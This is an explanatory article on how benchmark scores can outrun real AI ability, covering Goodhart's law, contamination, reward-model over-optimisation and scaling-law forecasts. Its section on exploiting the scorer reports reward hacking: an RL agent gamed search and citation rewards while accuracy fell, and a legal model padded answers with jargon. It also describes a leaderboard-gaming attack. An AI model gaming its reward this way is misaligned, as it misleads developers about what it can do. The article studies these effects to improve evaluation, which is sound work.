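# Over-optimisation, scaling and the debate over whether AI progress is on track

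## What it means for AI progress to be on track

Progress in artificial intelligence (AI) means that new models can do more tasks than earlier ones. Researchers mostly measure it with test scores, and forecasters extrapolate those scores to estimate when AI will reach a given level of ability. The scores have climbed quickly. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of questions designed to be hard for AI and to favour human experts, the best models gained 30 percentage points in a year, according to the annual *AI Index Report 2026* from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI. On OSWorld, which tests whether a model can operate an ordinary computer, accuracy rose from roughly 12% to 66.3%.

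People who accept these figures still disagree about what they show. Some see steady, perhaps quickening, growth in ability. Others suspect that part of the rise comes from over-optimisation, in which developers tune or select models so heavily for a measured score that the score rises more than the ability it stands for. Another disagreement is whether spending more on training will keep the growth going.

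### How developers train a language model

Most of the systems in this debate are large language models, programs that produce text one fragment at a time. A model contains billions of adjustable numbers, and training sets their values. In pretraining, the developer has the model predict each fragment of an enormous body of text from the fragments before it. After each prediction, an algorithm adjusts the numbers slightly to make the correct fragment more probable. Nobody has to write the answers, because the text already contains them. Jordan Fisher, in *Why AI is accelerating, and why we have little time left*, describes pretraining as letting the AI teach itself from reading and then giving it the entire internet to read. He gives GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, as an example of what reading leaves out. It had probably read most of the code on the internet and could answer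 many questions about code, but it could write only small pieces of code because it had had almost no practice.

In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks, and training adjusts it towards the attempts that score well. In the method that the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its R1 model of January 2025, the model writes a group of answers to one problem, and a program checks each answer against fixed rules, such as whether the final number is correct. Suppose two answers out of eight are right, and a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one 0. The average is 0.25, so the right answers score 0.75 above it and the wrong ones 0.25 below. After some rescaling, those differences determine how strongly training pushes the model towards answers like the right ones and away from answers like the wrong ones. Stanford HAI notes that the method needs neither labelled data nor a second model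 to judge the answers. It does need problems whose answers a program can check, and most benchmarks also consist of such problems.

Developers can improve AI models by scaling, which means increasing the computation, data or model size used to train or run them. One form of scaling is to let a trained model work longer on each problem, which raises its inference compute, the computation it uses while answering. Developers can also improve algorithmic efficiency by finding methods that reach the same performance with less computation. The difference between scaling and algorithmic efficiency matters for forecasts because a company may run short of money or chips while there are still better methods to find.

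### How a benchmark produces a score

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI models. In *The latest AI scaling graph*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus gives an example of a task from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests frontier models, meaning the most capable models at a given date. The model has to write functions that process payments and avoid duplicate transactions. The payments arrive at different times, from different time zones and in different currencies, and the code has to match pairs of them by loose rules, such as a permitted time gap or a conversion through several currencies. The full specification is 3,000 words long, and human experts took an average of 23 hours 37 minutes to write the code.

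To test a model on such a task, an evaluator passes it the specification through a harness, the software that gives the model tools, memory and repeated attempts during a test. The model writes and runs code until it submits a solution or uses up its budget, and a program marks the result. Several runs give a success rate for the task, and the average over all tasks gives the score. METR also relates success rates to human working times to derive a time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. Automatic marking requires solutions to fit a set format, so the tasks are less open-ended than real ones and call for less judgement. METR acknowledges this limitation, and Nathan Witkin counts it among the test's faults in *Against the METR graph*.

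How good even a clean result looks depends on how it is presented. GPT-5.1, which OpenAI released in November 2025, solved about 76% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which models fix software bugs. Stanford HAI also plots each year's best result as a percentage of a human baseline, and on that scale the 2025 figure is close to 100%.

Benchmarks also become less useful over time. Contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data, can raise a score without any gain in ability. A benchmark is saturated when the best models score too close together, usually near the top, for it to separate them. Leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND that language models drafted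 and people directed and checked. A chart that covers many years therefore has to combine different tests. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, does this by estimating a single score for each model from results on many benchmarks.

### Steady scores, real ability and future growth

The debate over whether AI progress is on track often conflates three questions about rising test scores. The first is whether the scores are rising at a steady rate. The second is whether they follow ability, so that a model that improves on a test improves as much on similar work outside it. The third is whether the rise will continue. A firm answer to one can leave the others unresolved.

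In a hypothetical case, a company releases a new model every six months and tests each one on the same public coding benchmark. Each time, outsiders also write new tasks of the same kind and difficulty, which no developer has seen.

| Model | Public benchmark | Fresh tasks | Cost of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 40% | $10 million |
| B | 50% | 45% | $100 million |
| C | 60% | 50% | $1 billion |
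| D | 70% | 55% | $10 billion |

The benchmark score rises by ten points with each release, but only half of the gain carries over to the fresh tasks. If the pattern of costs holds, the next ten points will cost $100 billion, which may be more than anyone will pay. A forecaster who saw only the benchmark column would predict 80% for the next model and miss both problems.

With different numbers, the answers would diverge in other ways. A much cheaper training method could let the rise continue for longer, but the public score would still overstate the gain on fresh tasks. If every model scored 99% on the public benchmark while later models solved increasingly hard fresh problems, the flat score would not reflect the real growth.

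A model can score well on a benchmark without being generally useful. By 2018, language models beat people on a reading comprehension benchmark but were still useless for most tasks, according to Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*. Timothy B. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, explains why the same could happen with today's harder tests. Benchmark tasks are well-defined, self-contained and easy to verify. Office work depends on other work and other people, its goals may change along the way, and colleagues may disagree about whether it was done well. How much this difference matters is unsettled. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* ranks the gap between clean, benchmark-like tasks and messy work among the four biggest open questions in forecasting artificial general intelligence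 (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of what a skilled person can.

Beth Barnes, METR's chief executive, said in an article carried by The Indian Express that she was unsure how long the upward trend METR has charted would continue.

### On track compared with what

Anyone who calls AI progress "on track" is comparing it with something, such as a past trend line, a published forecast, or the path to a named goal.

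The trend lines in this field are mostly exponential, and forecasters describe them by their doubling time, the time a quantity takes to double. METR at first found that time horizons doubled about every seven months, but with later models the doubling time fell to three or four months, as The Indian Express reports. A one-hour time horizon grows to about 3.3 hours after a year if it doubles every seven months, and to 8 hours if it doubles every four. A model that manages five hours after a year is ahead of the slow line and behind the fast one, so the claim that progress is on track means little until the speaker says which years the line covers. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) meant the fast line when they wrote in April, in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, that new models were continuing the trend of 2024 onwards.

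A published forecast is a stricter standard, because its writers committed themselves in advance. The best known is AI 2027, a 2025 scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, in which AI comes to speed up its own development. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) judged in November that reality was five months ahead of the scenario. They relied on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), an outside study of the company that makes the Claude models, and calculated from it that AI was making progress there 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Their five-month figure therefore depends on METR's estimates. In the same month, the futurist Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the scenario with the length of tasks that AI completes inside OpenAI and found the scenario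 more than a hundred times too high. The two findings do not directly contradict each other, because Lifland and colleagues compared the speed of AI development with the scenario, while Naam compared the length of tasks.

The third use of "on track" concerns progress towards a specific goal. OpenAI has said that it is "making strong progress" towards an AI researcher by March 2028, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The AI Futures Project defines its milestones by what a company would choose, so a Superhuman AI Researcher will have arrived roughly when a company would rather rely on AI with no human researchers than keep a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. Lifland and colleagues expect this in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development.

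Claiming that AI is on track for automated research requires much more evidence than claiming that it is on a trend line. Staying on the trend only requires scores to keep rising at the old rate, whereas being on track for automated research also requires that scores reflect ability and that the rise last until the goal is reached. Someone must also judge how far along the line the goal lies. Daniel Kokotajlo, for example, had assumed that a model would need a time horizon of three years at 80% success to reach an earlier milestone, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for programming. In April 2026 he lowered this to one year because a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed him. With a doubling time of four months, that change brings the milestone about six months closer even if the trend line stays the same.

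The wording of a goal can matter even more. Sarma and colleagues cite a survey of AI researchers in which the median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

### Who holds what

Epoch AI and METR are the main sources for the view that growth is steady or getting faster. ECI scores have risen steadily for years, as Naam himself grants. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) sets out METR's position in November 2026 and adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. For Anthropic alone, METR estimated that benchmark scores had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8, as quoted by The Indian Express). Outsiders can check little of this study because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR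 found most informative.

Naam and Marcus think the tests overstate what AI can do in real work. Naam cites company data in which models reach 80% success only on tasks that take minutes. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, he still expects "incredibly rapid AI progress by the standards of nearly any other technology" and doubts only that an intelligence explosion is near. Marcus praises the care that went into METR's tasks, but objects to measuring difficulty by human working time and to extrapolating from programming problems to intellectual work in general.

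Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* that a benchmark can overstate a model's capabilities when the training tasks resembled the test, and understate them when the model fails over something incidental, such as a CAPTCHA. They want to supplement benchmarks with open-world evaluations, in which researchers give a model a few long tasks in real settings and closely study what it does.

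Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* outlines another disagreement, over whether growth will continue. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas accept that progress has accelerated, but they find that each further unit of progress costs more than the last. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects models to improve at AI research as they have at mathematics, where they could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023 and now work on research problems.

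## How optimising for a test separates the score from the ability

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people rely on it for control. Goodhart's law is now usually stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." It applies to benchmark scores. More capable models tend to score higher on a test when nobody built them with that test in mind, but this link can weaken once developers work to raise the score.

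### Goodhart's law and its variants

Goodhart's law does not explain why optimising for a test weakens the link between score and ability, and the remedy depends on the cause. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. A test score is ability plus some error, so a developer who picks the model with the highest score also tends to pick one with a lucky error. If the candidate models' abilities have a standard deviation of 10 points and the test adds normally distributed error of the same size, a model that scores 20 points above average is, on average, only 10 points better than average. In general, the share of a score advantage that reflects ability is the variance of ability divided by the sum of the two variances. Manheim and Garrabrant hold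 that nobody can avoid this effect with an inexact measure. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of rational agents, suggests that it is the easiest of the four types of Goodhart effect to overcome, because Bayes' rule gives the right discount. The two views are compatible because the discount corrects the estimate of the chosen model's ability but does not improve the model.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation goes beyond the range in which people observed the link between measure and goal. A program that grades written answers may have learned from examples in which longer answers were better. That rule works at ordinary lengths, but a model trained to get high grades from it can end up writing far too much. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) mention in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that they had seen this in other experiments at OpenAI.

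In causal Goodhart, someone raises a measure by means that do not advance the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a teacher who drills pupils in test-taking, which makes results on one test a poorer predictor of results on another. A developer does much the same by drilling a model in the exact answer format that a benchmark's marking program accepts. Capable models tend to get the format right, but drilling a model in the format can raise its score without making it more capable.

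Adversarial Goodhart needs a second party with its own goals. Buyers use benchmarks to find the most capable model, while a company selling models wants to rank first. The company knows which tests buyers will look at, and it can publish only the results that make its model look good. *Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) lists selective reporting among the flaws of current evaluation and notes that it often falls within the field's norms.

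### Four routes to an inflated score

In AI testing, a score can outrun ability through contamination, training on look-alike tasks, reporting the best of many variants, or exploiting the scorer.

Developers usually guard against contamination by searching their training data for text that matches test questions. This catches verbatim copies but few paraphrases. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, looked for paraphrases in the training data of Olmo 3, a model whose training data is public. They retrieved the closest matches to each test problem and had an AI judge decide whether each match posed the same problem in different words. Every problem in MBPP, a benchmark of short Python programs, had at least one such duplicate, as did 76% of a set of contest problems from the website CodeForces. No standard filter removed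 more than 6.5% of the duplicates. The 100% figure for MBPP depends heavily on a second check, in which a stronger model reviewed the flagged pairs. The first judge wrongly flagged up to 5.5% of the unrelated pairs in a hand-checked sample, and with 100 or more matches per problem, a few such errors could give almost every problem a false duplicate.

Training on such duplicates can raise scores even on questions that have none. Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on rewritten versions of half the problems in MuSR, a benchmark of multi-step reasoning about short stories. Accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on both that half and the half left out of training. It stayed flat on a related benchmark of detective puzzles, but Olmo 3 scores near chance there, so a modest gain in reasoning could easily have gone undetected. In another experiment, they included duplicates at 4 per 10,000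 training items, their estimate of the natural rate. Scores on unseen MuSR problems still rose by 10 to 11 points. However, they had found no natural duplicates of MuSR in Olmo's data, so the experiment shows what contamination at that rate can do, but not how much it has inflated any published MuSR score.

A developer can train a model on tasks that resemble a test without using any of the test's questions. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, use the phrase "training on the test task" for practices that draw on knowledge of the evaluation tasks during training, and they do not regard it as malpractice. A developer who buys thousands of practice problems in the style of a popular coding benchmark has broken no rule, and the model may well get better at coding. But its score cannot be compared fairly with that of an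 equally able model that practised on something else.

Reporting the best of many variants inflates a score even when the test is secret and the training data contain none of its questions. Suppose a developer makes 20 variants of a model, all with a true score of 50, and their test scores have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 10. The highest of 20 such scores is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the best variant will score about 69 on average, 19 points too high. With 100 variants the excess is about 25 points, and with 1,000 it is about 32.

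A sampling error of 10 points is large, and a model that gets half its answers right has that much on a test of 25 questions. On a test of 500 questions, the error shrinks to about 2.2 points and the expected excess of the best score among 20 variants to about 4. Variants of one model also tend to fail on the same questions, so their errors move together and the excess shrinks further. Developers who try several private versions on a public leaderboard and publish only the best one benefit from this excess.

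A model can also exploit the scorer by earning points for something other than doing the task. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's account of reinforcement learning, describes an agent that could earn separate points for searching, citations and correct formatting. It learned to search heavily and to produce citations that looked well grounded. Its reward climbed to about 0.50 while the share of held-out questions it answered exactly right fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a model trained on legal reasoning lost 43 percentage points of accuracy on 320 held-out examples, while its answers became longer and included more citations and legal jargon. Two cases cannot establish how common this is, and in both the researchers could see the problem only because they measured accuracy separately.

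### Over-optimised reward models

The classic measurements of over-optimisation come from reward models. When no program can check an answer, developers ask people which of two answers is better and train a reward model to predict their choices. They then use the reward model's score as the training signal. In 2022, Gao and colleagues measured how far developers can raise that score before the true quality of the answers falls.

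Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so the researchers used a large reward model with 6 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) in place of people. They treated this "gold" model's scores as the true measure of quality. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, which they used to train smaller proxy models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and checked the results with the gold model. They optimised either by reinforcement learning or by best-of-*n* sampling, in which the language model writes *n* answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest.

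To measure how hard they had optimised, Gao and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the original model and the optimised one. This is the logarithm of how many times more probable an answer has become, averaged over the answers the optimised model gives, and it is zero if nothing has changed. They defined the distance *d* as the square root of the KL divergence. For best-of-*n* sampling, KL = log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, so picking the best of 1,000 answers gives a KL divergence of about 5.9 and a distance of about 2.4.

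The gain in gold score, *R*, fitted these formulas:

Best-of-*n*: *R* = *d*(α − β*d*)

Reinforcement learning: *R* = *d*(α − β log *d*)

The constant α sets the early gain, and β sets how quickly over-optimisation reduces it. Both can depend on the proxy's size and training data. Gao and colleagues chose the formulas because they fitted the data, and did not derive them from a theory. They chose the best-of-*n* formula using data up to *n* = 1,000, then tested it up to *n* = 60,000 and found that its predictions remained accurate.

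Differentiating the formulas shows that true quality peaks at *d* = α/(2β) for best-of-*n* and at *d* = e^(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the best-of-*n* formula gives the following gains, in standard deviations of the gold score.

| Answers sampled | Distance *d* | Gain in true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 150 | 2 | 1.00 |
| 22,000 | 3 | 0.75 |
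| 24 million | 4 | 0 |

The proxy score rises with each row of such a table, so a developer who watched only that score would never see a reason to stop optimising.

Noise alone cannot explain the fall. If the proxy were the gold score plus well-behaved random error, a higher proxy score would always mean higher true quality, though by less than the proxy score suggested. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart. Early in optimisation, the answers resemble the proxy's training data, and the proxy separates good ones from poor ones. Harder optimisation leads to answers unlike that data, where the proxy's errors are larger and the search favours whatever it overrates. Larger proxies had a smaller β, as one would expect if their errors were harder to exploit. In a related result, *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang,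 2024) proves that whether over-optimising is merely useless or harmful depends on the tail of the distribution of the gap between measure and goal. If very large gaps are not rare enough, hard selection can find them and make the outcome worse on the true goal.

### Later tests of the 2022 result

Part of the result also holds for other methods. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) covers methods that train a language model on preferences without a separate reward model. GPT-4 judged the answers, and its verdicts fitted the 2022 formula for reinforcement learning. A plain quadratic in *d* fitted about as well, so the formula's exact shape remains uncertain.

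Gao and colleagues found that more preference data helped, but they found no clean rule for how much. In September 2026, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias supplied one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, after repeating the experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. The peak gain in true quality grew with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If the gain were simply proportional to that root, increasing the data 500-fold, from 600 comparisons to 300,000, would raise the peak gain by only about 40%. For their smallest proxy, growth with the logarithm itself fitted almost as well. Under either rule, returns diminish steeply. They again used a model as the gold standard and did not test the rule with human preferences.

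A rise followed by a fall is only one of the ways true quality can change under optimisation. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) cites a 2025 analysis by Khalaf and colleagues in which, depending on the conditions, true quality can also rise throughout, fall from the start, or fall and then recover. The legal model in *Better Call Reward* lost accuracy almost at once. Across three early checkpoints, its accuracy on 84 held-out examples fell from 0.500 to 0.440 to 0.333 while the proxy reward rose. At the third checkpoint, the KL divergence was only about 0.007, far below the 0.19 that comes from picking the better of two answers. A KL divergence that was safe in the 2022 experiments therefore can't be assumed safe elsewhere. Gao and colleagues had themselves warned that a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour a great deal with little KL divergence.

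Developers can keep retraining the reward model on fresh judgements. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that this slows over-optimisation but that each round helps less than the one before.

These formulas don't apply directly to benchmark scores. A benchmark with a sound answer key does not start to overrate strange answers as a learned reward model does, and training for a benchmark can make a model more capable, though by less than its score suggests. Forecasts of AI progress depend on how the gap between score and ability changes over time.

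### When inflation fakes progress

Let ability mean the score that a model would get on fresh tasks of the same kind, and let inflation be the rest of its score:

score = ability + inflation

change in score = change in ability + change in inflation

If inflation is the same for every model, the score rises exactly as fast as ability. Suppose that every model for five years scores 20 points too high. Buyers who take the scores at face value will greatly overestimate what the models can do, but a forecaster who looks only at how fast scores rise will measure progress correctly.

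If ability rises from 40 to 50 in a year while inflation grows from 2 to 8, the score rises from 42 to 58. The final score is only 8 points too high, but 6 of the 16 points gained, more than a third, are inflation. Inflation can also shrink, for instance when developers clean their training data more thoroughly, and scores then understate progress.

To judge whether progress is real, researchers need to estimate how inflated scores are for both older and newer models, not just find one inflated score at one date. They can do this by measuring how far each model's score drops on new versions of a test.

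The same reasoning applies to quantities that grow exponentially, except that the error multiplies the score instead of adding to it. If a test always overstates time horizons threefold, the measured doubling time is still right, but a forecast will reach any given horizon about 1.6 doublings too early. That is a little over six months if the doubling time is four months. If the overstatement itself doubles every year, the measured doubling time is wrong too, and a measured value of four months means the true value is six.

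Selecting the best of many variants is unlikely to produce a long rise in scores. On the 500-question test, going from 20 variants to 1,000 adds only about 3 points to the excess, and the next 3 points would take vastly more variants. Contamination and training on look-alike tasks, however, could grow for years as training data expand and developers prepare more practice tasks. Spiesberger and colleagues hypothesise that growing contamination explains part of the rise in reasoning scores, but they searched only one developer's data.

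The evidence is more direct for MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. Newer models scored higher on it than older models pretrained with the same amount of computation, which suggested that developers had learned to use computation more efficiently. After Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues adjusted for training on the test task, old and new models followed the same curve, according to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' summary of *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. The apparent gain in efficiency on this benchmark was therefore growing score inflation. Accuracy still rose with computation after the adjustment, so the gains from scaling remained. The work dates from 2024 and does not show how inflation has changed since.

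### Why reusing a test set can do little harm

Scoring many models on the same test set adds little error by itself, provided developers fix the models before seeing any results. Suppose a test has 4,000 questions drawn at random. A standard statistical bound guarantees, with 95% confidence, that one model's score lies within 2.1 percentage points of its true value. For all 1,000 models in a group at once, the margin grows only to 3.6 points.

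Scores can rise without any gain in ability when developers use earlier scores to design the next submission. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) studies this problem on Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning competitions that keeps the test answers secret and returns a score for each submission. The paper describes an attack that requires no knowledge of the subject. The attacker submits many random lists of yes-or-no answers, keeps the lists that happen to score above 50%, and submits the majority answer for each question. The final list scores well on the questions used for the leaderboard but no better than chance on any others. This false gain grows with the square root of the number of submissions.

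Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, shows a participant a new score only if it beats their previous best by a clear margin. Otherwise it repeats the old score. This hides the small chance differences between submissions that an attacker could otherwise combine. Each new best also raises the score to beat, so random submissions can improve it only a few times. Blum and Hardt prove that the error grows at most with the cube root of the logarithm of the number of submissions. Increasing submissions from 100 to 10,000 multiplies the attacker's gain by ten under the ordinary system, but raises this bound by only about a quarter.

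Blum and Hardt also replayed 1,785 submissions from a Kaggle contest on predicting photo quality. The Ladder's rankings were almost the same as Kaggle's, because there was little overfitting to correct. The leading entries scored slightly worse on the public leaderboard than on the data Kaggle had held back for the final ranking. Overfitting would have produced the opposite, and the difference was within chance. Blum and Hardt suggest the reason is that competitors are in effect following the Ladder already when they consult the test set only to see whether their latest attempt clearly beats their best one.

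The protection weakens when one participant holds several accounts. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the amount of test data the Ladder needs for a given accuracy then grows in proportion to the number of accounts. The theory also covers only what leaks through the returned scores, so it offers no protection when test questions are in the training data, when developers train on similar tasks, or when a model exploits the scorer. Still, for a large test with secret answers, the theory makes it unlikely that repeated scoring alone explains years of rising results.

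## What scaling laws predict about future gains

Scaling laws are formulas that estimate how well a model will predict text, given its size, the amount of training data and the computation (compute) used to train it. Researchers fit them to many smaller training runs and extrapolate to larger ones. They are the main quantitative reason to expect that more spending will produce better models, and they also show how expensive each improvement will be.

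### The formulas for loss

Scaling laws predict a language model's loss, which is lower when the model predicts text better. The model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, averaged over a long text. A loss of 2 corresponds to a typical probability of e^(−2), or about 14%, for the right token.

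In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained models with from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens of web text. Loss fell as a power law in model size, data and compute, as long as the other two were not limiting performance. For compute *C*, spent in the best way, they found *L* = (*C*₀/*C*)^0.050, where *C*₀ is a constant. Ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 11%, and halving the loss takes about a million times the compute. The trend showed no sign of levelling off over more than six orders of magnitude, though Kaplan and colleagues noted that it must flatten before the loss reaches zero.

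Two years later, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models at Google's laboratory DeepMind and fitted a formula with an explicit floor:

*L*(*N*, *D*) = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

Here *L* is the final loss, *N* the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. *E* = 1.69 is the loss that even an ideal model would have, because text is not perfectly predictable. The second term, with *A* = 406.4 and α = 0.34, is the extra loss from the model's limited size. The third, with *B* = 410.7 and β = 0.28, is the extra loss from limited training data. Developers can reduce only the second and third terms.

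Training takes roughly *C* = 6*ND* arithmetic operations, so on a fixed budget a larger model sees fewer tokens. Minimising the formula under that constraint gives a best model size proportional to *C*^(β/(α+β)) and a best number of tokens proportional to *C*^(α/(α+β)). Both removable terms then shrink in proportion to *C*^(−αβ/(α+β)), which is *C*^(−0.154) with the published exponents. Since 10^(−0.154) is about 0.70, ten times the compute removes about 30% of the removable loss.

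The next table applies the formula to Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model that Hoffmann and colleagues trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. In the table, parameters and tokens grow in equal proportion, which is close to the formula's optimum and gives almost the same 30%.

| Compute (Chinchilla = 1) | Parameters | Tokens | Removable loss | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.25 | 1.94 |
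| 10 | 220 billion | 4.4 trillion | 0.17 | 1.86 |
| 100 | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 0.12 | 1.81 |
| 1,000 | 2.2 trillion | 44 trillion | 0.09 | 1.78 |

The first tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by about 0.07 and the third by less than 0.04, although the third requires a hundred times as much compute as the first.

The two groups disagreed about how to divide additional compute between model size and data. For ten times the compute, Kaplan and colleagues recommended a model 5.5 times as large and only 1.8 times the data, while Hoffmann and colleagues recommended increasing both about 3.2-fold. Hoffmann and colleagues attributed part of the disagreement to Kaplan's training schedule, which was the same length for every run and so understated how well short runs could perform. They then tested their advice by training Chinchilla with the same amount of compute as DeepMind's earlier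 model Gopher, which had four times as many parameters and less than a quarter of the data. Chinchilla scored 67.5% on the academic test MMLU, more than 7 points above Gopher, an improvement that a forecast based only on compute would have missed.

The published constants were wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 data points from the positions and colours of dots in one of Hoffmann's charts and fitted the formula again. The original constants implied about 70 training tokens per parameter. The new fit gave about 20, in line with Hoffmann's other two methods and with Chinchilla itself. The main cause of the error, which one of Hoffmann's lead authors confirmed, was a fitting program that had stopped too early. Rounding in the published paper made the fit worse.

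With the new exponents, 0.348 and 0.366, ten times the compute removes about 34% of the removable loss, a little more than before. But the new floor is higher, at 1.82, so the removable loss at Chinchilla's size is only about 0.16, down from 0.25 with the old values. Besiroglu and colleagues found that the published formula fits the runs poorly, and by their estimate it overstates the remaining improvement by more than half. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats a scaling law as a local empirical model because different experimental regimes can have different slopes.

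### Why a smooth loss does not fix the scores

Scaling laws predict a model's loss, but users care about how well it performs tasks. To forecast this, researchers have to estimate task performance from loss, which is much less reliable than predicting the loss itself.

The best-known difficulty in predicting future gains is emergence. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that it could not have been predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that most such jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. For example, if an answer has ten tokens and a model gets each one right independently with the same probability, raising that probability from 80% to 95%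 raises the chance of a fully correct answer from about 11% to 60%.

| Chance of getting each token right | Chance of a fully correct answer | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.6% | 4.0 |
| 75% | 5.6% | 2.5 |
| 90% | 35% | 1.0 |
| 97% | 74% | 0.3 |

As models grow, an all-or-nothing score stays near zero and then rises sharply, while the number of wrong tokens falls steadily. Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on OpenAI's GPT-3 family with two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, the jumps disappeared. When they generated more test questions, even the smallest models did better than chance on the all-or-nothing score, which earlier tests had been too small to detect. They also found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities other researchers had claimed on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks,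 were measured by either an exact match with the right answer or a multiple-choice mark of right or wrong.

The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) rejects the conclusion that the claimed abilities disappear under different metrics, and calls the threshold that Schaeffer and colleagues used for emergence on BIG-Bench notably strict. Other work has found tasks on which a more lenient metric removes only some of the irregularity. Even where the choice of metric does explain a sudden jump, the explanation helps forecasters less than it seems to, because the all-or-nothing score is often the one that matters. For example, a program with one wrong line may not run. Long answers also magnify small errors in a forecast. If an answer needs 100 correct tokens, a model that gets 97% of tokens right succeeds about 5% of the time, while one that gets 98% right succeeds about 13%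 of the time.

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that scores improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell on only 18 of them, or 39%. On the rest, scores fell as loss improved, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, varied too noisily to fit or showed no trend. The text used to measure loss could even change which of two training datasets looked better. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, one dataset looked better with web text and the other with program code. Some of the irregularity comes from the experiments themselves. On one benchmark, a trend seemed to be missing from a set of models only because their losses covered too narrow a range.

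Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues at Apple got much better results in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) by predicting accuracy directly from compute, without using loss. Their formula is −log *Q* = *A*/*C*^α, where *Q* is accuracy, rescaled on multiple-choice tests so that guessing counts as zero, *C* is compute, and *A* and α are constants fitted separately for each benchmark. They fitted the formula on smaller runs, then predicted scores on twelve benchmarks for runs up to 6.7 times larger. The average error was 2 percentage points, and the largest, on grade-school maths problems, was 5.6.

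That is a success under favourable conditions. Krajewski and colleagues kept the data mixture and the ratio of tokens to parameters constant, which frontier developers do not do from one release to the next. They also left out runs that scored within 5 points of chance when fitting the formula. The method can therefore extrapolate scores that have begun to rise, but it cannot predict when a model that still fails completely will start to succeed.

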